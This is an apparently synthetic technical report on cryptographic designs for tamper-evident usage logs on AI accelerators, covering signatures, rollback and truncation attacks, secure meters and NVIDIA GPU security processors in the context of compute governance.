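# Cryptographic designs for tamper-evident append-only compute usage logs

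## Why AI chips might keep usage logs, and the basic tools

A compute usage log records how much work an AI chip has done. AI chips, also called accelerators, are the processors that train and run large AI models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that NVIDIA sells to data centres. A log is append-only if new entries are added at the end and old entries never change. It is tamper-evident if a later check will detect any entries that have been altered, deleted or reordered. Engineers already run logs like this for other purposes, such as the public lists of certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Protecting a log on an AI chip is harder, because the party with the best reason to falsify it also owns the chip, the power supply and the disk that stores the log.

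### Who would want the log

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers), and it gives the developer extra duties such as risk assessments and incident reports. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible working rate for NVIDIA's H100, does 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour. At that rate, reaching the threshold takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips working for 29 days. A developer that trained on those 10,000 chips for 31 days but reported only 27 would appear to be under the threshold and could avoid the extra duties.

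Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on figures that developers report about themselves, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them. The US rule, which applied above 10²⁶ operations, ended in January 2025 when a new executive order revoked the order behind it, so the European threshold is the one still in force.

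Treaty partners have the same problem with higher stakes. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe how each side suspects the other of breaking the rules, fears falling behind, and races ahead too. Credible evidence of the other side's restraint would ease that pressure. The paper also identifies a possible benefit for the companies that sell and own chips. A government that could monitor how chips are used might have less reason to extend export bans to more countries, though the paper acknowledges that the government might need extremely high confidence before rolling back any existing ban.

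Cloud customers, who pay by the chip-hour, also want accurate logs so that their bills match the work done. A cloud company gains by overstating usage, while a developer near a threshold gains by understating it, so a log that serves both purposes has to resist inflation as well as concealment.

### The parties, and the trouble with a spreadsheet

The designs in this report involve three parties. The operator owns or runs the chips and controls the machine around them, including its power and storage. The verifier is the outside party that checks the log, which could be a regulator, an auditor, a treaty partner, or the cloud customer above. The chip maker designs the chip and puts the first secrets into it. The logging unit is a protected part inside the chip or on its board that reads the counts and signs the records.

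If the operator just sends the verifier a spreadsheet, the figures come from software on a machine that the operator administers. The operator can change the software, edit the file, or keep two versions of it. Cloud billing records are somewhat better because the provider collects them for its own commercial reasons, and Ansari counts them among the few sources that regulators could use today. But each provider's records cover only its own business, and a company that runs its own chips has no such records.

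True log entries can also mislead. Ansari cites a model from the research organisation RAND in which a developer conceals a training run by recording it as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. The run is as large as the one that trained BLOOM, an open language model, which took 5.8 × 10²³ operations. All 58 entries could be true. Signed counts from the chips would not show that these jobs formed one run, but they would establish the total the jobs must add up to, and the operator could not have written that total itself.

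### The basic tools, on three records

For example, a chip's logging unit might write a record every hour over one morning, each with a sequence number and the running total of operations so far.

| Record | Hour ending | Running total of operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00 | 1.44 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2 | 11:00 | 2.88 × 10¹⁸ |
| 3 | 12:00 | 4.32 × 10¹⁸ |

The operator would prefer the last total to be 2.90 × 10¹⁸, so that the chip seems to have idled from eleven to twelve.

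A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short number of fixed length, called the hash. SHA-256, a common one, gives a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The same record always gives the same hash. If 4.32 in the record is changed to 2.90, the new hash bears no visible relation to the old one. With a sound 256-bit function, finding any two inputs with the same hash takes around 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is infeasible. So a verifier who noted the hash of record 3 at noon can hash the record again years later to check that it hasn't changed. But anyone can compute a hash, so if the operator supplies the record and its hash together, the verifier can't tell whether the operator altered the record before hashing it.

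A message authentication code (MAC) solves this problem with a secret key. The logging unit feeds the key and the record into a function, often one built from a hash, and gets a short tag. A verifier with the same key repeats the calculation and checks that the tags match. The operator doesn't have the key, so it can't compute the tag for an altered record, and a random guess at a 128-bit tag has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right. However, anyone who can check a tag can also make one. A domestic regulator and a company might accept this, but two rival states would not, because the accused could always claim that the accuser had invented the record, and no third party could settle the dispute.

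With digital signatures, the logging unit keeps a private key for making signatures, and everyone else gets a public key that can only check them. In RSA, an older scheme, the public key could be the pair 3233 and 17 and the private key 2753, though real keys use far larger numbers. Suppose a toy hash turns record 3 into 2790.

- To sign, the logging unit raises 2790 to the power 2753, divides by 3233 and keeps the remainder, which is 65.
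- To check, the verifier raises 65 to the power 17, divides by 3233 and keeps the remainder, which is 2790. It matches the hash, so the signature holds.

If the operator rewrites the record, its hash changes to another number, such as 1014, and the signature 65 no longer matches. Making a signature that matches requires the private key. Anyone can work out the key in this small example by factoring 3233 into 61 × 53, but nobody has publicly shown a way to do this with the 617-digit numbers of a common real key size. Newer chips mostly use elliptic-curve signatures, which are based on different mathematics and take up only 64 bytes at a common size.

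O'Gara and colleagues base what they call compute accounting on this. The chip has meters for clock cycles or some other sign of activity, and it makes its own key pair. The owner shares the public key before measurement starts. The chip then signs the measurements with the private key, and the verifier checks them.

However, signatures don't prevent an operator from withholding records. The operator can hand over records 1 and 2, both valid, and keep back record 3. The sequence numbers would expose a missing record 2, but not a missing last record. Much of the design work in a usage log goes into this problem and related ones.

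In a related attack, the verifier asks for the latest signed total and the operator replays last month's reply with its original signature. A nonce, short for "number used once", lets the verifier detect this. The verifier sends a fresh random number with the request, and the logging unit signs that number together with the record. A replayed reply contains the wrong number. The nonce proves that the chip signed after the verifier asked, but it doesn't prove that the record is the newest one.

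None of this helps unless the signing key belongs to the chip. Otherwise, the operator could make a key pair on a laptop, sign invented records and send the public key to the verifier. The defence is a root of trust, a small hardware block that the chip's other security checks depend on. The chip maker puts a private key in this block during manufacture and issues a certificate that ties the matching public key to that chip. The block also checks the first piece of code before the chip runs it, that code checks the next piece, and so on. According to Ansari, NVIDIA's H100 already has both parts, with keys fused into the chip during manufacture and a boot process that accepts only signed firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip).

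The verifier has to trust the chip maker, because a maker that kept copies of the keys, or certified a chip that does not exist, could forge any log. That is a significant risk for a country that buys its chips from a rival's national champion.

A genuine chip with a valid key can still produce a false usage log if the operator has loaded modified firmware that counts only every second operation. Attestation addresses this by having the chip sign a statement of its identity and the firmware it is running, usually as a set of hashes called measurements. NVIDIA uses attestation in Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for owners of its data-centre GPUs. A software agent on the host computer requests the GPU's measurements, which the GPU signs with a key whose certificates lead back to the root of trust. NVIDIA's servers then compare the measurements with reference values from the original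 firmware build and return a pass or fail. The check runs daily or on demand on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, but not on the older Hopper chips.

The last tool is the trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor whose code and data the operating system and, in principle, the machine's owner cannot access. A logging unit could do its counting and signing there. But Intel's version, SGX, has been broken many times. One attack, Plundervolt, worked by lowering the processor's voltage at a critical moment, and designers of a usage log have to assume that the operator can do the same.

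### Tamper-evident is not tamper-proof

A tamper-evident log makes tampering detectable but does not prevent it, much as the seal on a medicine bottle shows whether someone has opened it. A tamper-proof log, which the operator could not alter at all, would be a stronger guarantee, but nobody can promise that on a machine the operator owns, because the operator can wipe the disk or drill into the chip. A tamper-evident log is useful only if somebody checks it and treats a broken or missing log as a breach.

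Ansari argues that the weaker promise is the right goal, and sorts the likely cheats into three tiers to show why. A company avoiding a reporting duty will mostly look for software flaws, which signed firmware and a proper root of trust can handle. Well-funded groups in permissive countries can buy equipment to read keys from a chip's power consumption or disrupt the chip with voltage glitches. States have laboratories that can open and rewire a chip, but only one at a time, and doing that to thousands is not economically plausible. The goal is therefore to make cheating cost more than compliance for the first two tiers and to leave traces that an inspector can find for the third, roughly as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear material.

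The tiering is sensible but has a gap, which Ansari also points out. A state that inserts a backdoor during chip design or manufacturing compromises a whole production run at once, so the difficulty of tampering with many chips individually no longer offers protection. A more immediate problem is that manufacturers designed today's chip protections for clouds where customers share hardware. These protections keep a customer's data safe from other people but do not cover physical attacks on the GPU, while a usage log has to stay accurate even if the hardware's owner tries to alter it.

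### Where things stand in late 2026

No chip maker publicly offers an accelerator with a sealed usage log. Fleet Intelligence is the closest service in wide use. The GPU signs its integrity measurements, but a software agent on the operator's own machine sends the usage figures to NVIDIA. This suits the service's main purpose, since an operator looking for idle or overheating GPUs has no reason to falsify the figures, but it would not satisfy a verifier who doubts the operator.

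Ansari's April 2026 paper is a taxonomy of 20 hardware-level mechanisms for governing AI, each rated on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, or speculative. On-chip metering is rated "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Power monitoring and physical inspection are rated as currently deployable. The paper finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, including metering, are also the least mature.

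The literature describes three ways to build a meter. The first spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip. Each block would need up to 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up to 400 million, or half a per cent of an H100. Ansari doubts that blocks this small leave room for defences against power analysis and glitching. The second puts a separate guard processor in a sealed enclosure, where it monitors everything entering and leaving the AI chip. This reduces speed, but nobody has yet published by how much. The third and cheapest reuses the performance counters that GPUs already have. Engineers built these for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari rates this approach the weakest against someone determined to cheat.

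The paper repeats an earlier estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the chips, which would then take four more years to spread. On that timeline, a programme that began today would reach wide deployment between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. A strong push from a government might shorten development, but the chips' spread depends on how fast data centres replace their hardware.

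That push has not come, because lawmakers in Washington are focused on smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The main legislative response is the Chip Security Act. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted at length in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether a chip has gone illegally to a forbidden destination. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic on-site audits. The bill also calls for a rule on reporting failed checks to the department, including signs that someone has disabled or spoofed the mechanism.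 These provisions cover tampering with location checks, but an exporter could comply fully without keeping any count of a chip's operations.

As of early December 2026, the bill is close to passage. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His approval was the last one the plan needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), and the text of the package was due within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so passage looks likely, though the final wording may differ from the March version.

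The industry has started to move in the same direction. On November 30 NVIDIA announced that it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for companies outside the US that rent out its GPUs, so that those companies can verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs. A year earlier NVIDIA had presented it as optional and stressed that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology. The March text of the Chip Security Act also has a second stage, in which the Commerce Department would study "enhanced" mechanisms and may then require them. By Rehman's reading of the deadlines, this could take about four years from enactment.

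## Deciding what the log must prove when its owner controls the machine

Most research on secure logging assumes that a machine is trustworthy until someone breaks into it. Schneier and Kelsey's 1998 design, which many later systems built on, aims to protect entries made before the attacker arrived. A usage log has no such trusted period, because the operator controls the machine from the start. Commercial tools often trust the operator. Amazon's CloudTrail, which keeps integrity digests for cloud logs, depends on Amazon being honest, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that this assumption fails when the operator is a party to the dispute.

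*Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues, 2017) is a closer match. It describes a small trusted program on a server that may be hostile. The server can't read or change the program, but it can stop and restart it, drop or replay its messages, and give it an old copy of its saved data. On an AI chip, the logging unit corresponds to the program and the operator to the server. The saved data is the log state, the few values the logging unit needs to resume after a power-off: the latest hash, the sequence number, the running total and the current key.

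### Five properties, and what the verifier needs for each

"Tamper-evident" covers several promises, and a log can keep some of them while breaking others.

Integrity means that nobody has changed a record since the logging unit signed it. To check this, the verifier needs only the chip's public key and the maker's certificate for that key.

Order means that the records appear in the sequence in which the logging unit wrote them, with nothing inserted, swapped or removed from the middle. Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging* calls the combination of order and integrity "stream integrity". If each record carries a sequence number and the hash of the record before it, the public key is again nearly enough to check order. The verifier also needs proof, taken when the chip goes into service, that the log exists, because an operator who deletes the whole log could otherwise claim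 there never was one.

Completeness is harder to prove, and it has two parts. First, the log must still contain every record the logging unit wrote, which the verifier can check only by learning the log's true length from another source. Second, those records must cover every operation the chip performed, so the verifier also needs a separate measurement of the chip's work. Financial auditors similarly distinguish occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (the books contain every event), as Zhao (2026) explains in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. Auditors test completeness by starting from outside evidence, such as a third party's confirmation, and tracing it into the books.

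A log is fresh if it is the current one. A nonce isn't enough to show this, because a logging unit running on last month's log state will still sign a new nonce. The verifier also needs the last checkpoint it accepted, which is a signed statement of the log's length and latest hash at one moment. If the log is shorter than the length recorded in that checkpoint, it is out of date.

The last property is that everyone sees the same history. Without it, a regulator and a treaty partner could hold different logs from the same chip, each of which passes every test above. According to *Think Global, Act Local* (2020), the standard definitions for verifiable logs rule out conflicting answers to one client but allow different checkpoints for different clients. Attestation doesn't prevent this either. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) shows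 that a provider could write to one log and show users another, with both running the approved software. In the paper's design, each log generates its own key pair, and users check that every reply comes from that key. A verifier of AI chips could likewise record one log key per chip at registration, but it would still have to compare its checkpoints with other verifiers' checkpoints.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, argue that a log is not tamper-evident, regardless of its mathematics, if its keeper knows that nobody will audit a new entry.

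### Why a shortened log can look honest

Truncation is the removal of the newest records so that the shorter log still passes its checks. Ma and Tsudik found that three well-known designs, Schneier and Kelsey's among them, all missed it. The records that remain still agree with each other and with their tags. For a log whose owner controls the machine, the problem goes deeper than any one design:

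1. An honest log of 1,000 records passes every check.
2. The log grew only at the end, so its first 950 records were once the whole log. An operator who handed them over at that moment would have been honest, and the verifier would have been right to accept them.
3. The logging unit had a log state at that moment too. If that state sits in storage the operator controls, the operator can copy it then and put it back later. Encryption and signatures don't prevent this, because the old copy is genuine.
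4. After a restart, the logging unit carries on from record 950. It gives every answer it would have given then, including signatures over new nonces.
5. The verifier now faces two possible pasts. In one the chip stopped at record 950, and in the other it went on to 1,000 and the operator cut 50. The records, signatures and replies are identical in both, so any test that rejects the cheat also rejects the honest operator.

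Step 3 is rollback, which means restoring the log to an older state. A TEE does not prevent this on its own. *TEE Is Not a Healer* (Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman, 2025) explains that a TEE's protection lasts only while the program runs, and that someone can revert the stored state undetectably once the power is off.

Only outside information that differs between the two pasts can show which one happened. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for genetic designs, draws the same conclusion for its own audit log, and its checker accepts a latest hash and an entry count kept elsewhere. Zhao proves more generally that if two histories leave the same records but a claim is true in only one of them, a sound rule can return only "undecidable" for that claim.

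A verifier can use the date as outside information to notice that a log has stopped. If the chip writes a record every hour and the last record is 50 hours old, the verifier knows that something has happened, but the operator can say that the chip was switched off. Ma and Tsudik's remedy for truncation, a single combined tag over the whole log, works against an intruder who breaks in after the records are written. It doesn't stop an operator, who can save yesterday's log with its tag and present both today.

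### 1,000 records cut to 950

Suppose each record covers one hour, in which the chip performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations, the working rate used earlier. The full log totals 1.44 × 10²¹ operations, and the cut hides 7.2 × 10¹⁹ of them. The same cut on 10,000 chips hides 7.2 × 10²³ operations, more than BLOOM's entire training run used. What the verifier can find depends on what has happened to the chip.

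| Evidence | Chip holds its true counter | Log state rolled back too | Chip reported destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures and order of the 950 records | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Fresh signed reply from the chip | Shows 1,000, so the cut is visible | Shows 950, so the cut passes | None |
| Outside checkpoint at record 900 | No conflict | No conflict | No conflict |
| Outside checkpoint at record 980 | Conflict | Conflict | Conflict |

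In the easiest case, the operator has deleted 50 records from the disk but can't alter a monotonic counter inside the chip. This counter is a stored number that only goes up and survives power-off, though where to put one on an AI chip is a separate problem. The logging unit signs the count along with the verifier's nonce, and the signed count of 1,000 doesn't match the 950 records left on the disk. If the protected memory also holds the running total, the operator has removed only the hourly detail, because the signed total is still 1.44 × 10²¹. With the counter alone, the verifier knows that 50 records are missing but not what was in them. It would be prudent to count them as 50 hours at full speed.

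The counter also protects log state stored on the operator's disk. Each time the logging unit saves its state, it raises the counter and includes the new value in the saved copy. After a restart, it compares the saved value with the counter. Brandenburger and colleagues warn that a crash between raising the counter and saving the state leaves the two values unequal, so the trusted program flags an honest server as dishonest. In a design that saves its state at every record, though, a single crash can explain a gap of one but not a gap of 50.

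If the operator has also restored the log state from record 950 and no counter contradicts it, the chip signs for the false length. The verifier can then detect the rollback only with an anchor, meaning a checkpoint that an outside party already holds. An anchor at record 980 proves the rollback, because the same chip has signed for 980 records and now signs for 950. An anchor at record 900 would not reveal it. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) says of a similar log that entries after the newest checkpoint fall outside the guarantee, so the exposed window is one checkpoint period.

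The window reopens after every anchor. With daily anchors, an operator could save the log state just after each one, run the chip for 23 hours, restore the saved state, let the chip write a single record and submit the next checkpoint on time. The anchors would never conflict, and the chip would appear to work one hour a day. Frequent anchors prevent later changes to the records they cover, but they can't show that a chip was off.

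If a chip is reported destroyed, nobody can read its counter, which may have stood at 1,000. The anchor at 980 shows that at least 30 records are missing, but nobody can determine whether another 20 followed. Ma and Tsudik have each log end with a special closing record, so that a log without one must have stopped abnormally. This is useful for chips that an operator retires in good order, but it doesn't distinguish a chip that died in a fire from one that the operator smashed, because both logs will lack the closing record.

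### Five ways for use to go missing

Truncation gets the most attention in the literature, but it is only one way that records of a chip's work can fail to reach the verifier.

The simplest case is work that was never counted. The operator may have disabled the meter, found a kind of work the meter doesn't register, or used chips without a logging unit. Zhao proves that signatures, hash chains and even independent checkpoints of the submitted log can't show that the log is complete, because an unrecorded action changes none of them. Zhao also cites a test on AI agents in which a hash chain over the log kept by an agent's own software flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

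For chips, the outside log could be a measurement of electricity. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of a GPU's supply current with a Rogowski coil, a sensor that fits round the power cable. The recordings, which covered idling, training and inference, were enough to check the operator's declared work without examples of forbidden work. But if the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording what declared work looks like, the monitor can later miss hidden training. Electricity readings also can't reveal chips in a building the verifier doesn't know about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) treats undeclared computing as a separate goal and leaves it out of scope.

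Work can also be counted but never recorded. A logging unit that holds the current hour's count in ordinary memory loses it if the power fails at minute 59. An operator willing to restart that often could keep nearly all work out of the log. *ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes the same attack on a program that limits password guesses. If the program answers before forcing its counter to disk, an attacker can interrupt it before the write, and the guess is never counted. Rollback protection doesn't help, because no old data has been restored. Shiina and colleagues' system avoids this problem by committing the record before it releases the data, and withholding the data if the commit fails. This added 0.44 per cent to task time on a benchmark for AI agents. A chip could follow the same rule by logging an allowance of operations before it performs them, though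 it would need to do so in large batches.

Truncation comes next, along with a closely related attack, the fork. In a fork, one log has two continuations, and the operator shows each to a different party as the only one. After the rollback in the example, the logging unit writes a new record 951 with different contents from the old one. Both records carry valid signatures. Anyone who holds both can prove the operator cheated, so the operator must prevent anyone else from getting both.

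A machine's owner can fork a log without a rollback by cloning, which means launching a second copy of the same trusted program. Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, examined 72 proposals that use Intel's TEE and found 14 open to cloning, including three whose monotonic counters already stopped rollback. A logging unit that exists once, as a fixed block of hardware, can fork only through a rollback, so a sound counter prevents both attacks. A logging unit that runs as software in a TEE also needs a way to ensure that only one copy is running.

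Last, records can disappear with the chip, as in the reported fire. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect a company that faces random inspections to confine any detectable tampering to a few devices it could plausibly report as lost. One such report proves nothing, so the verifier has to look at how often the company reports losses.

### Operators who fear being caught, and operators who don't

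All of this assumes that the operator minds being found out. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who cheat only if they expect to escape detection, from overt ones, who break the rules openly. They class domestically regulated companies as covert. Such a company can share the secret with only a few trusted employees because any of them might talk, although dozens took part in Volkswagen's emissions fraud. A state in a verification treaty is also covert, but it could assign hundreds of specialists to cheating and might have helped design the chip. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient against both.

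A state that has decided to abandon the treaty, by contrast, doesn't need to forge anything, since it can stop handing over logs. The verifier keeps the history up to the last anchor and learns that something has changed, which may be a valuable warning, but the state can keep using the chips.

Stopping them requires mechanisms that prevent cheating. Petrie and Aarne discuss an enclosure that permanently disables the chip when someone tampers with it, and firmware that periodically needs a new licence, which a regulator could withhold until auditors have seen evidence of compliance. Owners have good reason to dislike both, because a mechanism that can disable a chip can also be used to sabotage it, as the paper acknowledges. A state is unlikely to welcome one that a rival helped to design. A log that only detects cheating imposes much less on the operator, which is probably why it is easier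 to agree on.

### What happens when the chip notices a rollback

The distinction between detecting an attack and withstanding it also applies inside the logging unit. Chu and colleagues define a rollback attack as one that makes disk reads reflect only a prefix of earlier operations. A program has rollback detection if it always notices such an attack, and rollback resistance if it always recovers to a state it could have reached without the attack.

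Suppose the logging unit restarts and reads 1,000 from its counter, but finds a log state from record 950. It can't rebuild the missing 50 records, because the operator had the only copies. Continuing from 950 would make the log false, so the unit must either stop or start a new stretch of log with a signed note that 50 records are missing. Either way, the operator has caused a visible loss of service or data instead of creating a false history. Chu and colleagues describe this as detection turning a rollback attack into a denial-of-service attack.

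That is a good exchange against a covert operator, provided that someone is held responsible for the loss. Hardware fails often enough to make a lost log easy to explain, even though most failures would leave a well-made log intact. Petrie and Aarne recount that Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,000 H100s, suffered 466 interruptions in 54 days, and that Meta traced 78 per cent of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware problems. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) describes how an attacker can alter a log and then crash the machine, so that the crash appears to have caused the damage. Shiina and colleagues accept that users may be unable to tell an attack from an accident, so they make the provider responsible for keeping the records available. A compute agreement could likewise hold the operator responsible for missing records, whatever the cause.

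Rollback resistance would prevent the loss, but only if another machine still has the data. Chu and colleagues' system copies disk writes to backup machines and restores them after an attack, with an overhead of at most 19 per cent in most of their tests. An operator who runs every machine in the building can switch off the backups too, so a usage log needs at least one copy somewhere the operator can't reach. A checkpoint is small enough to send there every hour.

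## Getting counts from the compute units into a signed record

A signature protects a number only after it is signed. Before that, the number starts as activity in an arithmetic unit, builds up in a counter, crosses the chip and reaches the processor that writes the record. A false value that enters anywhere along the way still gets a valid signature. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even if a secure cryptoprocessor (the small component that stores keys and signs) works perfectly, nobody can trust its output when its input is corrupt.

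### One count, step by step

During the hour that ends at noon, a GPU runs an instruction on one of its tensor cores, which multiply small blocks of numbers. The instruction multiplies two 16-by-16 matrices and adds the result to a third, which takes 4,096 multiplications and 4,096 additions, or 8,192 operations. Chip makers don't publish the wiring behind their counters, so the route described below, from compute unit to signed record, is generic.

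| Place | What happens there | Who could falsify the count | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor core | Finishes the instruction and sends a pulse | The chip maker, or an operator who finds an instruction that sends no pulse | Wire the pulse to the multipliers, so that any use of them counts |
| Counter | Adds one to a stored number | Anyone who can reset or pause it | Allow no reset or pause |
| On-chip bus | Carries the number across the chip | Any other block that can write to the bus | A private wire, or a firewall on the bus |
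| Firmware processor | Converts pulses to operations and writes the record | Anyone who can load different firmware | Signed firmware, with its version in the record |
| Signing engine | Signs the record | Anyone who can pass it other data to sign | Accept records from the logging unit only |
| Driver and disk | Store the record | The operator, who can delete it but not alter it | Sequence numbers and anchors |

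O'Gara and colleagues point out that even if a chip has a secure counter and a secure processor, the bus between them can still be open to tampering. Some accelerators consist of several pieces of silicon in one package, so a count might have to travel from one piece to another. For parts that someone could separate and recombine, they propose pairing, in which the components compare identifiers and do not work with a component they were not paired with.

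### Why a performance counter is not a meter

The performance counters on today's GPUs count arithmetic operations, memory accesses and data transfers. Programmers find slow code by setting a counter to zero, running a piece of code and reading the result, so the user has to be able to control the counter. If a usage log relied on these counters, an operator could reset one at 11:50 and at noon report ten minutes of work for the whole hour, or 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations instead of 1.44 × 10¹⁸. Anyone with administrator rights on the host computer can also forge or suppress the counts on current GPUs, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026).

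O'Gara and colleagues use the term "secure meter" for a counter whose value the user cannot control. They write that it should cover arithmetic operations, total instructions, tensor-core use, memory traffic and traffic leaving the chip. Measuring several quantities helps because an operator who hid arithmetic would still have to explain the accompanying memory traffic.

The paper would allow resets in set circumstances, such as the renewal of a licence. A usage log does not need them, because the counter can run freely while the logging unit subtracts the last reading from the new one. The counter has to be wide enough that the logging unit cannot miss a full cycle between readings. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a 64-bit counter of single operations returns to zero after 12.8 hours. If the counter instead goes up by one for each 8,192-operation instruction, it takes 12 years.

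A secure meter also needs a private read path, a connection that the logging unit uses to read the counter and that no other software can use. This prevents the reading from being replaced in transit. It also hides detailed counts from other users of the machine, who might use them to learn about the model.

Finally, the signature should cover the chip's identity, the firmware version and the interval as well as the count. Otherwise an operator could present an idle chip's reading as a busy chip's, or use a quiet hour's reading for a busy hour. A verifier also couldn't tell a count made by faulty firmware from one made after the fix. Ideally, each record gives the counter's value at the start and end of its interval. Record 3 then has to start at the value where record 2 stopped, so work done between them can't be left out.

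### The security processors on an NVIDIA GPU

The H100 already has some of the parts. NVIDIA built them for confidential computing, a mode that protects a cloud customer's data and code from the company running the machine. NVIDIA has published few details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced the system together from patents, open driver code and intercepted messages between the driver and the chip. They describe three small processors that do most of the security work:

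- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the signatures on the firmware for the GSP.
- The GPU System Processor (GSP) manages the chip's resources and agrees encryption keys with the driver.
- The Secure Processor (SEC2) checks and decrypts incoming data and commands. According to NVIDIA's patents, it also produces the attestation report, and it alone can read the identity key that NVIDIA burns into the chip.

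A logging unit could use all three, but it isn't clear how they would divide the work. In a talk, NVIDIA engineers assigned attestation to the FSP, while the patents assign it to SEC2. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary. It matters more for a usage log, because the signing processor needs a protected route from the counters.

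The GPU also has a firewall that could help provide that route. Gu and colleagues scanned about 4.2 million positions in the 16-megabyte window through which the host computer reads the GPU's control registers. In normal mode, 7.94 per cent of the positions returned a non-zero value. In confidential mode, only 1,042 positions (0.02 per cent) did, and nearly all the rest returned zero. A similar barrier could hide a meter from the host. NVIDIA has not documented what the 1,042 remaining registers do, which a verifier would want to know.

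A GPU's attestation report has no field for usage. It holds a block that identifies the driver and firmware versions, and 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration. The chip signs the report with a key derived from both its built-in secret and its firmware measurements. A report that passes the verifier's checks establishes that a genuine GPU is running approved firmware, but a GPU that idled for a month could return the same measurements as one that trained a model all month.

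The protections also don't secure a usage log against a company that trains models on its own chips. Confidential computing keeps out the host but gives the customer's virtual machine (a software-defined computer running on the host) full rights to configure the GPU, and such a company controls both. The meter would therefore need a zone that is closed to the host and the virtual machine, and it would have to run in every mode, because an operator can leave confidential mode off. NVIDIA's design also does not guarantee that the system will stay available.

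Gu and colleagues found a weakness in the message queue between the driver and the GSP. Encryption covers the contents of each message but not the queue's bookkeeping data, so a hostile host might be able to reorder, repeat or drop requests. They reported this to NVIDIA and recommend encrypting the bookkeeping data too. For a usage log, keeping the driver out of the measurement is a better remedy. The logging unit can take readings on its own timer and number each one before it leaves the protected zone.

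### The delay before protection

Even if every part is sound, there is a delay between an event and the protection of its log entry. When a program opens a file on an ordinary Linux computer, for example, the kernel (the core of the operating system) can write an entry to a memory buffer, and separate software collects it later. Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Logging to the Danger Zone*, found that entries took 25 to 250 milliseconds to reach the log. An intruder who gained full control within that time could remove the evidence of the break-in before any secure log received it.

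An H100 at the working rate used here does 10¹⁴ operations in 250 milliseconds, which is negligible against a threshold of 10²⁵. If a reading of the running total is lost, the next one includes the same work, as long as the counter itself is intact. The delay is more serious for single events such as a firmware change, a reset or a switch of mode, because a lost entry for one of these can't be recovered from later totals.

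KennyLoggings, which Paccagnella and colleagues built in response, protects each entry as the kernel creates it. The kernel computes a MAC over the entry, replaces the key with one derived from it, and only then puts the entry in the buffer. An intruder who breaks in after that can get only the new key, which can't produce a valid MAC for an altered version of the old entry. The intruder can still delete the entry, but the deletion will be detectable once later entries are in the log.

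Paccagnella and colleagues report that this adds 340 nanoseconds per event and slows programs that generate many log entries by 8 to 11 per cent. The slowdown increases when many threads (parallel streams of work) need the protected step at once, because only one can use it at a time. In a test that read single bytes, it grew from about 20 per cent to 48 per cent as the number of threads increased. An accelerator with more than a hundred compute units would have a much longer queue. It makes more sense to count in simple hardware beside each unit and do the cryptography only when the logging unit takes a reading.

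KennyLoggings reveals that an intruder deleted entries but can't recover them. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado) addresses this by sending entries to a separate device that can add to its log but accepts deletions only from a remote administrator. Sending each entry immediately would be too slow. A 512-byte message over USB takes about 90 microseconds, which allows roughly 11,000 messages a second, while a busy machine can produce hundreds of thousands of entries a second.

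HardLog therefore divides events into two groups. Before a critical event, such as starting a program or changing permissions, the machine sends everything in its buffer and waits for the device to confirm receipt. Other events go ahead immediately, and their entries follow within a fixed limit:

maximum delay = 2*t* + *c*

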